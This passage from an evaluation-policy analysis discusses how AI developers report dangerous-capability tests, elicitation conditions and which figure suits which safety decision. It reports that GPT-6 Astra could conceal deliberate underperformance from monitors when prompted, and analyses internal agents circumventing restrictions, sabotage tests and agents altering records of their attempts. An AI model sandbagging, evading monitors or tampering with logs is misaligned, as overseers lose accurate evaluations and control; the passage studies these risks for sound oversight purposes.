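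SaferAI expects frameworks to include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It also notes that better scaffolds can make new protections necessary even when the model stays the same. The overall scores combine these points with others, such as internal audit, on which seven of the 12 companies scored zero, so a low total doesn't show that a company tests its models badly. The rating measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic and Google have since changed their frameworks.

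SaferAI found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, readers can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. OpenAI keeps such a log for its system cards. It revised the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

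### What eight companies disclosed about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' published reports with the EU elicitation rule in November 2025. It looked at one model from each of eight companies and noted which elicitation methods the company mentioned. For Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it found none. The other three had reported the following:

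| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute or attempts | Flexible token limits in cybersecurity; five attempts at long virology questions | 12 attempts at hacking puzzles and cyber ranges; several attempts in self-improvement tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity; 50 in tests of deception |
| Scaffold | Cybersecurity | Used, but tests not specified | Cybersecurity, AI research and deception |
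| Tools | Weapons and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Prompting | Weapons tests, with changes based on failed answers | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and cybersecurity |
| Helpful-only model | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

Even the better reports are hard to compare. Five attempts at a virology question and 50 at a hacking task are both "repeated attempts", but they support different claims. Google's tests on AI research used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but how the time is divided can change the score, so readers need to know the number and length of the runs as well as the total.

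The comparison records whether a company mentioned a method, so it does not credit careful work that went unreported or penalize careless work that was reported. Some of the models also predate the rule, since the Code appeared in July 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 in January and Meta released Llama 4 in April. Still, an outsider cannot tell from what the companies published how hard anyone tried to bring out the dangerous abilities of those two models.

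In June 2025, Stein-Perlman examined whether the results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic support the conclusion that their models are safe, and concluded that they mostly do not. The companies often published scores that looked high, particularly in biology and cybersecurity, without explaining why a model with those scores was still safe. He also thought the companies elicited too little of their models' capabilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much they were missing.

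His first complaint would apply even if elicitation were perfect. Suppose a company reports that its model answers 60% of the questions on a virology test, where experts average 22%, and says the model lacks dangerous capability. Readers would need to know which necessary step the model still can't do. METR made a similar point about gpt-oss when it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High.

### Three results from late 2026

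By autumn 2026, developers were publishing much longer documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages. It has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cybersecurity and manipulation, each no longer than two pages. Its biology chapter also covers deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because he often had no way to tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead.

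Most people will never read 217 pages. They will see an announcement, a news article or a summary, which can easily omit the test conditions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's 100% score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench in its opening paragraph. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra achieved this score without its safeguards, and that the public version refuses to write working exploits.

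Public reports of the Zero Energy test, described earlier, included more of its conditions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the safeguards were off, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs and their cost.

The table lists the conditions for one result from each of three models. "Not given" means the detail is missing from the account named in the row, though the developers' and the institute's full technical reports may contain it.

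| Result | Safeguards | Scaffold | Token budget | Attempts | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench (Finance.ua) | Off | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time (Mathur) | Off, according to the AI Security Institute | Not given | Limit not given; median cost of $168 per success | 12 | Not given |
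| Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its first cyberattack level (summary quoted by Mowshowitz) | Off | Not given | Not given | Not given | No figure, but "approaching" leaves some margin |

All three accounts describe a model without its usual protections, so none gives a typical-use figure. Readers learn that a typical success cost $168, but not when the institute would have stopped an unsuccessful run. That cutoff matters most for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429. An infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run, which Mathur reports separately instead of counting as a failure.

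The choice of test can matter as much as the conditions. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a further test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. A profile would need both the easier and the harder results to show the model's large improvement and its limits.

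Even these figures may be too low. Finance.ua reports that Astra could sometimes conceal deliberate underperformance from monitors when testers prompted it to evade them, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model withheld information in its ordinary reasoning. The concealment finding makes Astra's failures on tests weaker evidence that it lacks a capability. It doesn't show that Astra held back on ExploitBench, where it could not have scored higher.

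The numbers in a system card also differ in importance. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to decide between levels from "additional informational assessments". The first group is the better starting point for checking a decision.

System cards contain some evidence about ordinary use, but it mostly concerns mistakes and misbehaviour. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on false statements in cases that users had flagged. Another section forecasts misbehaviour from a simulation of employees' work with the coding agent Codex. According to Finance.ua, the simulation drew on more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra triggered about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Neither flagged cases nor the work of OpenAI's employees represents typical use. But the simulation shows that a developer with usage records can test a model on realistic work before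 releasing it, and the same method could measure how often the model completes that work.

### Why developers leave details out

There are plausible safety reasons for some secrecy. A full account of how testers got a model to plan a biological attack would help an attacker do the same. Publishing test questions also allows later models to memorise them. California's SB-53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify what they removed. Anthropic's August report has a section on the scope of its redactions.

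Companies also have commercial reasons to disclose less. Mowshowitz attributes the vagueness of Google's account of its safeguards to trade secrets. A company may not want competitors to copy a scaffold that gets much more out of a model. Telling outsiders exactly where a threshold lies would also make it easier to accuse the company of crossing it. Crossing a threshold can be expensive. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards when Astra reached Critical, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

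These reasons do not apply to most of the blanks in the table. An attacker gains very little from knowing that testers made 12 attempts or stopped each one at 50 million tokens. A developer could say whether safeguards were on, and name the kind of scaffold, without publishing any prompts or code. Secrecy is easier to defend for the content of dangerous tasks and the prompts that worked. Even then, a developer can show the material to a regulator or an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did with METR.

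### Academic papers and the models they test

Independent research has reporting problems too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched an academic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 evaluated a model and met their other criteria. They compared the models tested in these papers with the best public model available at the time of each test.

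They measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 has a value of 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on it, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

That estimate depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests. Most papers don't report this, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the missing dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the earlier estimate. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing a current model, so the smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. The evidence that papers usually lag behind the frontier is strong, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

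The paper distinguishes several reasons a result may be misleading. A study may use an old model, or a weaker member of a current family, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o was available. It may also fail to report its configuration, including the tools and whether reasoning was on. In the notation used earlier, the first two change the model m and the last concerns the configuration c. The paper's "publication elicitation gap" is therefore a broader concept than an elicitation gap, which concerns a single model.

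Small losses from separate features of a test can compound. If nine features each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, the test captures 63% of that performance (0.95^9). At 90% each, it captures 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor also build an example from published coding scores in which only about 12% remains. But several steps in that example change the model as well as the setting, and real settings can compensate for one another, so the example illustrates compounding but does not measure a typical loss.

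Many people use free or cheap models, so a study of a weaker model may describe typical use better than a test of the most expensive system. But it is a mistake to present the result as a finding about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) and that the practice is becoming more common. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested a small model with no web search and reasoning turned off.

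Readers often can't recover the missing conditions from the paper itself. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was turned on. By contrast, the medical chatbot study described earlier named its models and dated its conversations, so readers can judge how far the findings still apply.

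Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, and they stress that a newer model might also have failed. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist that journals would enforce and funders would make a condition of grants. They also want funders to help researchers get access to models, because a checklist would reveal outdated or badly configured tests but would not give researchers the resources to run better ones.

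## Which figure suits which safety decision

Supporters of the three figures often have different decisions in mind. Someone who worries about terrorists wants the maximal figure, a clinic manager wants the typical-use figure, and someone about to publish a model's weights wants a forecast of what the model could do after future enhancements. On a fourth view, all of them may be right, because no figure is best in general and evaluators should choose the one that fits the decision.

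The US government already tests models differently for different purposes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangers to national security. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards for this work. CAISI also helps the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that this work will include hands-on tests in real federal workflows. Either kind of test would be a poor substitute for the other, because one measures what a terrorist could do with a model and the other measures how well it helps an agency with its paperwork.

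### Choosing the purpose before the test

NIST set out this approach in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. It released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). One of its main recommendations is that evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's line that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST describes this as an emerging practice.

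The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave more detail in July 2026, still citing NIST's January draft. It told evaluators to decide on their purpose first, because the purpose affects which tests they choose and how they score and report them. It suggested using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

The network recommends elicitation for typical-use figures too. For example, if a test cuts off long answers that the real product would show in full, the score will be too low even as a typical-use figure.

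Both documents mainly concern automated tests, so they are of limited help in choosing between the figures. The network leaves out uplift studies, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Smith notes that NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective when a person takes part in the task, as ordinary users do. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question which methods can distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability.

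### Four questions about the decision

Evaluators can choose a figure by asking four questions:

- Who chooses the configuration?
- How does the cost of a false alarm compare with the cost of missing a real danger?
- Can anyone reverse the decision?
- How long must the decision hold?

The relevant figure depends on who chooses the model's configuration. For an attacker, it is the most that attacker could get from the model, and for ordinary staff or customers, it is what they typically achieve. When an AI agent picks its own methods, no human user's skill limits it, so evaluators need to know the most it could do with the access it has.

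### When a small chance of danger justifies restriction

A developer or regulator can err by restricting a safe model (a false alarm) or by leaving a dangerous one unrestricted (a miss). Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss, and p the probability that the model is dangerous.

Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of pM. Restriction is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

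p > F/(F + M)

The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

A lower cut-off calls for more thorough testing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a quick test would detect the danger half the time and a thorough test 95% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. If the quick test finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to about 5.3% (0.05/0.95). If the thorough test finds nothing, it falls to about 0.55% (0.005/0.905). With a cut-off of 1%, only the thorough test could justify leaving the model unrestricted. With a cut-off of 50%, the developer would need neither test, because the initial 10% is already below it. The more harmful a missed danger would be, the lower the cut-off and the stronger the case for the maximal figure, because finding no danger is convincing only after a thorough search.

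With the same numbers, restricting the model after a clean quick test has an expected loss of about 0.95F. If the developer also runs the thorough test, the chance of missing a danger falls to about 0.53%, an expected loss of 0.52F when M is 99F. The thorough test is therefore worth running if its cost, including any delay, is less than the difference of about 0.43F.

Nobody can measure F and M precisely, and they depend partly on values. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST says that trade-offs between measures depend on the values relevant to the context, and that organisations should resolve them openly and be able to justify the result. The network gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, which may care more about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through.

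The cut-off also depends on who sets it. A developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm through lost sales, while other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, M falls from 99F to 9.9F and the cut-off rises from 1% to about 9%. This is a reason for a regulator to set the cut-off, or at least for the developer to publish its estimates.

The rule gives little guidance when M is enormous. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about one in a million, and no existing test can show that the probability of danger is that low. Anyone who accepts that ratio has to restrict every model that might be dangerous or rely on protections that would work even if the model were dangerous.

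### How reversibility changes the cut-off

A miss does less harm when the developer can reverse the decision. Suppose a dangerous model does 3F of harm a month. If the developer would notice and withdraw it after three months, M is 9F and the cut-off is 10%. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for 33 months, M is 99F and the cut-off is 1%.

This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If one attack in the first week could do most of the damage, withdrawing the model later would help much less.

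The longer a decision must hold, the more it depends on a future-enhanced figure. A developer that will retest in three months can rely mainly on the current maximal elicited figure and a small safety margin.

The table applies the four questions to six decisions. These assignments are judgements, and the last column shows where reasonable evaluators could disagree most.

| Decision | Who chooses the configuration | Is it reversible? | Leading figure | Supporting figure | Main dispute |
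|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Anyone who downloads them | No | Future-enhanced, without safeguards | Maximal, after fine-tuning | How much allowance to make for models already available |
| Securing weights against theft | The thief | Not after a theft | Maximal, without safeguards and after fine-tuning | Future-enhanced | Whether the forecast should lead |
| Offering a model behind safeguards | Users, within the provider's limits | Mostly | Maximal, with safeguards on | Maximal with safeguards off, and typical-use | How far to trust the safeguards |
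| Using a model inside the developer's company | Staff and the agents themselves | Partly | Maximal, with the agents' real access | Records of ordinary use | Whether ability or behaviour matters more |
| Adopting a system in a hospital or agency | The organisation and its staff | Usually | Typical-use, compared with work without the system | Worst cases and reliability | Whether benchmarks can replace a trial |
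| Tracking progress over time | The evaluator | Yes | Maximal, with constant effort | Typical-use, from repeated trials | Whether to give every model the same settings |

### Copies that the developer can't recall

The future-enhanced figure should lead when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then modify the copies and nobody can recall them. The developer has less to forecast if it fine-tunes the model the way an attacker would. The typical-use figure still helps estimate F, because an unnecessary restriction does more harm if ordinary users would gain a lot from the published model.

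The rule can also account for marginal risk if M includes only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If attackers could do half the harm with existing models, M falls from 99F to 49.5F, but the cut-off rises only from 1% to about 2%. The cut-off would rise a lot only if attackers could do almost all of the harm with existing models.

People who distrust forecasts could use the measured maximum as the main figure and add a safety margin. This changes the presentation more than the decision, because a measured score of 40 with a margin of 15 leads to the same action as a forecast of 55.

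A thief has the same freedom as someone who downloads published weights, but the theft may never happen. Here F is the cost of unnecessary security. Suppose a stolen dangerous model would do harm equal to 99F, and better security would reduce the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. Better security would then reduce the expected harm by 15% of 99F, so M is about 15F and the cut-off is about 6%. Ordinary users keep access to the model, so F may be much lower than it would be for withholding the model from the public.

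When deciding how to secure a model against theft, a developer can rely mainly on the maximal figure if they can strengthen security as soon as a test shows a new danger. But security may take longer to build than the interval between tests. In that case, the developer should plan from the future-enhanced figure. Because a thief keeps the copy, that figure should extend to cover the time that a stolen copy would remain useful.

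### A model behind safeguards

A developer that offers a model through its own service needs maximal figures both with and without safeguards. Its safety decision depends most directly on the figure with safeguards, provided that skilled testers tried to defeat them.

Readers who disagree about how far to trust the safeguards can reach very different estimates of how often attacks will succeed. Suppose attackers succeed in 60% of attempts without safeguards and 2% with them. If there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak before the developer can respond, the expected success rate is 7.8% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%). A reader who considers the jailbreak certain would expect 60%.

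Attackers may not need a jailbreak if their questions look ordinary. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark by Scale AI and CAISI, has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI tested roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISSI is the centre's new initials). The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question was potentially dual-use.

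Many of those answers would also help legitimate chemists, so the result doesn't show that the models should have refused. Accuracy on questions also doesn't show how much the answers would help a novice in a laboratory. But the result suggests that testers should try ambiguous requests as well as openly harmful ones.

The typical-use figure informs the decision by showing the model's benefits and the drawbacks of its restrictions, such as GPT-6.2's reduced usefulness for permitted cybersecurity work. A developer that considered only attackers would leave these drawbacks out of F.

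### Agents inside the developer's company

A developer may give its own agents access to code, computers and training systems that customers can't reach. The main figure reported for these agents should be the most harm they could do with this access while the company's monitoring is on. Testers could measure this by instructing the agents to attempt sabotage in a copy of the company's network.

Records of ordinary work show how often agents try to get around restrictions without being told to. Estimating how many of those attempts will succeed also requires the success rate from sabotage tests. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month, and the agent seriously tries to get around a restriction in one out of every 100,000. That is ten attempts a month. If half of such attempts succeed in the sabotage tests, the company should expect about five successes a month.

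The calculation assumes that agents would do about as well in unprompted attempts as in the tests. They might do better, because an agent may try harder when it has its own reason to act, or worse, because it may act by accident and without a plan.

If agents become able to defeat the company's monitoring almost every time they try, a maximal figure will no longer distinguish a safe deployment from a dangerous one. The main evidence would then be how often agents try, but the company could hardly rely on its records of those attempts, because a capable agent might be able to alter them.

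A company can shut down an agent, but that wouldn't undo damage outside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's engineers also keep changing the agents' tools. The company should therefore repeat the tests whenever the agents get new tools or wider access, without waiting for a scheduled date.

### Adopting a system in a hospital or agency

A hospital knows who will use a system and which product they will have, so it needs a typical-use figure, together with a figure for the same staff working without the system. Suppose a model working alone judges the urgency of patients' conditions correctly in 90% of cases, while nurses are right in 78% of cases with the model and 80% without it. A hospital that saw only the 90% figure would pay for a system that made its decisions slightly worse.

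Cancelling the contract wouldn't undo an injury to a patient, so the hospital should look at the worst errors as well as the average and begin with a small pilot. The maximal figure also matters if outsiders can reach the system, since someone might, for instance, try to extract patients' records from a chatbot.

Small clinics may not be able to run a trial. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations that lack time, expertise or resources, though it says they cannot meet every objective. A clinic could use a benchmark to rule out weak systems, but it would still need evidence from people like its own staff and patients before relying on a strong one.

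NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers another approach, a four-stage method that lets an organisation build an assessment around its own objectives. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, the results may be hard to compare. Organisations could reduce the cost and the variation by sharing trials. The General Services Administration and CAISI plan something similar for the federal government, with guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt.

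### Tracking progress over time

Someone tracking progress wants a change in the score to reflect a change in the models. Suppose one model scored 40% in 2025 after a week of elicitation, and its successor scored 60% in 2026 after two months. If the older model would score 50% with the 2026 methods, only 10 of the 20 points come from the newer model, and the other 10 come from better elicitation. The tester should therefore keep the elicitation effort constant, or retest the older model whenever the methods improve.

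Testers can put equal effort into each model without using identical prompts. The network recommends the same scoring rules for every model but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find what each model can do. However, testers who choose prompts for each model may put more work into the one they know best. Evaluators can report results for both identical and model-specific prompts or, where budgets matter, show the score across a range of budgets.

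Secret test questions also help keep the scores in a series comparable. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that scores models on blind datasets, which developers can't use for training. The programme uses the same measures for every model and starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

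A series of maximal figures would still not show changes in how well people use the models. A health ministry that wants to know whether chatbots are improving patients' decisions needs repeated trials with patients, even if scores from expert testing rise every year.

### The risk of confusing readers

Critics can object that three figures, each with its own conditions, are too much for most readers. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists a related trade-off between informativeness and comprehensibility. It also lists one between informativeness and freshness, and a profile with more figures would take more work to keep up to date.

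A profile can keep all the figures and show each reader the relevant one first. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that does something similar with published test results. Researchers can see the settings and missing details, while policymakers and other readers get a plain-language summary of the same records. A missing prompt setting, for example, becomes a sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

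The researchers interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Everyone in the policy group said policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. Responses to the system were generally positive, but the researchers have not yet systematically studied how well people use it. We therefore can't assume that readers would understand a three-figure profile just because it separates the figures clearly.

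Using only one figure would also cause confusion. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki, who says a single number is "often insufficient" to describe the performance of complex AI systems. A reader who sees an unlabeled "40%" may take it for the score a customer gets, the score an attacker can get or a limit the model will never exceed.

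### The risk of choosing the convenient figure

A more serious objection is that reporting several figures lets a developer choose which one each audience sees. It could advertise the maximal figure to customers and cite the typical-use figure when a regulator asks about danger. Both statements could be accurate, yet each audience would get the wrong figure for its decision.

Publishing only one figure would not prevent this, because the developer could still choose the conditions that produced it. Evaluation Cards covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, though some of these details may exist in documents the system didn't collect.

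Developers' own reports were especially incomplete. In the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had published results, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

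A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the leading figure for each decision before anyone runs the test. The network already considers it good practice for evaluators to preregister, meaning that they agree on their objectives and methods before they collect data. But Reuel and colleagues found no links to preregistered plans in their collection, so the practice is either rare or poorly documented.

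The rule would also have to cover announcements. It could require a company that quotes any figure from its profile to state the conditions beside it and link to the leading figure for the decision at hand. A developer might still manipulate the rule, for instance by describing a wide release as a limited trial so that a less demanding standard applies. A regulator would need to judge what the developer is doing as well as check its numbers.

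### A sample profile entry

The following entry, dated 1 December 2026, is for an imaginary model and uses invented numbers. The model's task is to break into a practice network. The test has 400 tasks, none of which were used to tune the model.

| Figure | Score | Conditions | Uncertainty | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-use | 14% with the model, 7% without it | 400 IT workers without security training, half of them using the public product; one task each and a two-hour limit | Difference of 7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13) | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the product changes substantially |
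| Maximal, safeguards on | 40% | Five skilled testers for six weeks; public product; one attempt of up to 50 million tokens | 95% confidence interval 35% to 45%; better elicitation could raise the score | 1 March 2027 |
| Maximal, safeguards off | 62% | The same team and budget, with fine-tuning and the best scaffold they found | 95% confidence interval 57% to 67%; better elicitation could raise the score | 1 March 2027 |
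| Future-enhanced, safeguards on | 55% by 1 June 2027 | A criminal group with $50,000 and access to the public product | 90% forecast interval 42% to 68% | 1 June 2027, or sooner if a major new technique appears |

The confidence intervals for the maximal figures reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks. They don't include the elicitation gap, so it appears separately in the entry. The forecast interval is wider because it also allows for unknown improvements.

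Suppose the developer considers a score of 60% dangerous. The measured score with safeguards on is well below that. But if errors in the forecast follow a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-four chance that the criminal group will reach 60% by June. If the developer's cut-off for that chance is 10%, it couldn't leave the model unrestricted until June without checking it again. The March expiry date requires a new test before then.

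If the same developer wants to publish the weights, it should use the score with safeguards off. That score is already above 60%, so the developer doesn't need a forecast to see the problem.

Some standard documents would have no place for this entry. The templates by Amironesei and Dunietz cover a model's architecture and parameters but exclude classifiers that screen its output. They leave whole systems to future work because documentation practices for systems are less mature. The 14% figure and both figures with safeguards on describe a product, including its classifiers, so a profile that follows the templates without adapting them could describe only the underlying model.

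A company that wants to train its IT staff would start with the typical-use row. It would see that the model helped people like its own workers, but the gain might be as small as one point. The 62% would be irrelevant, since its workers would have neither the fine-tuned model nor six weeks for each set of tasks.
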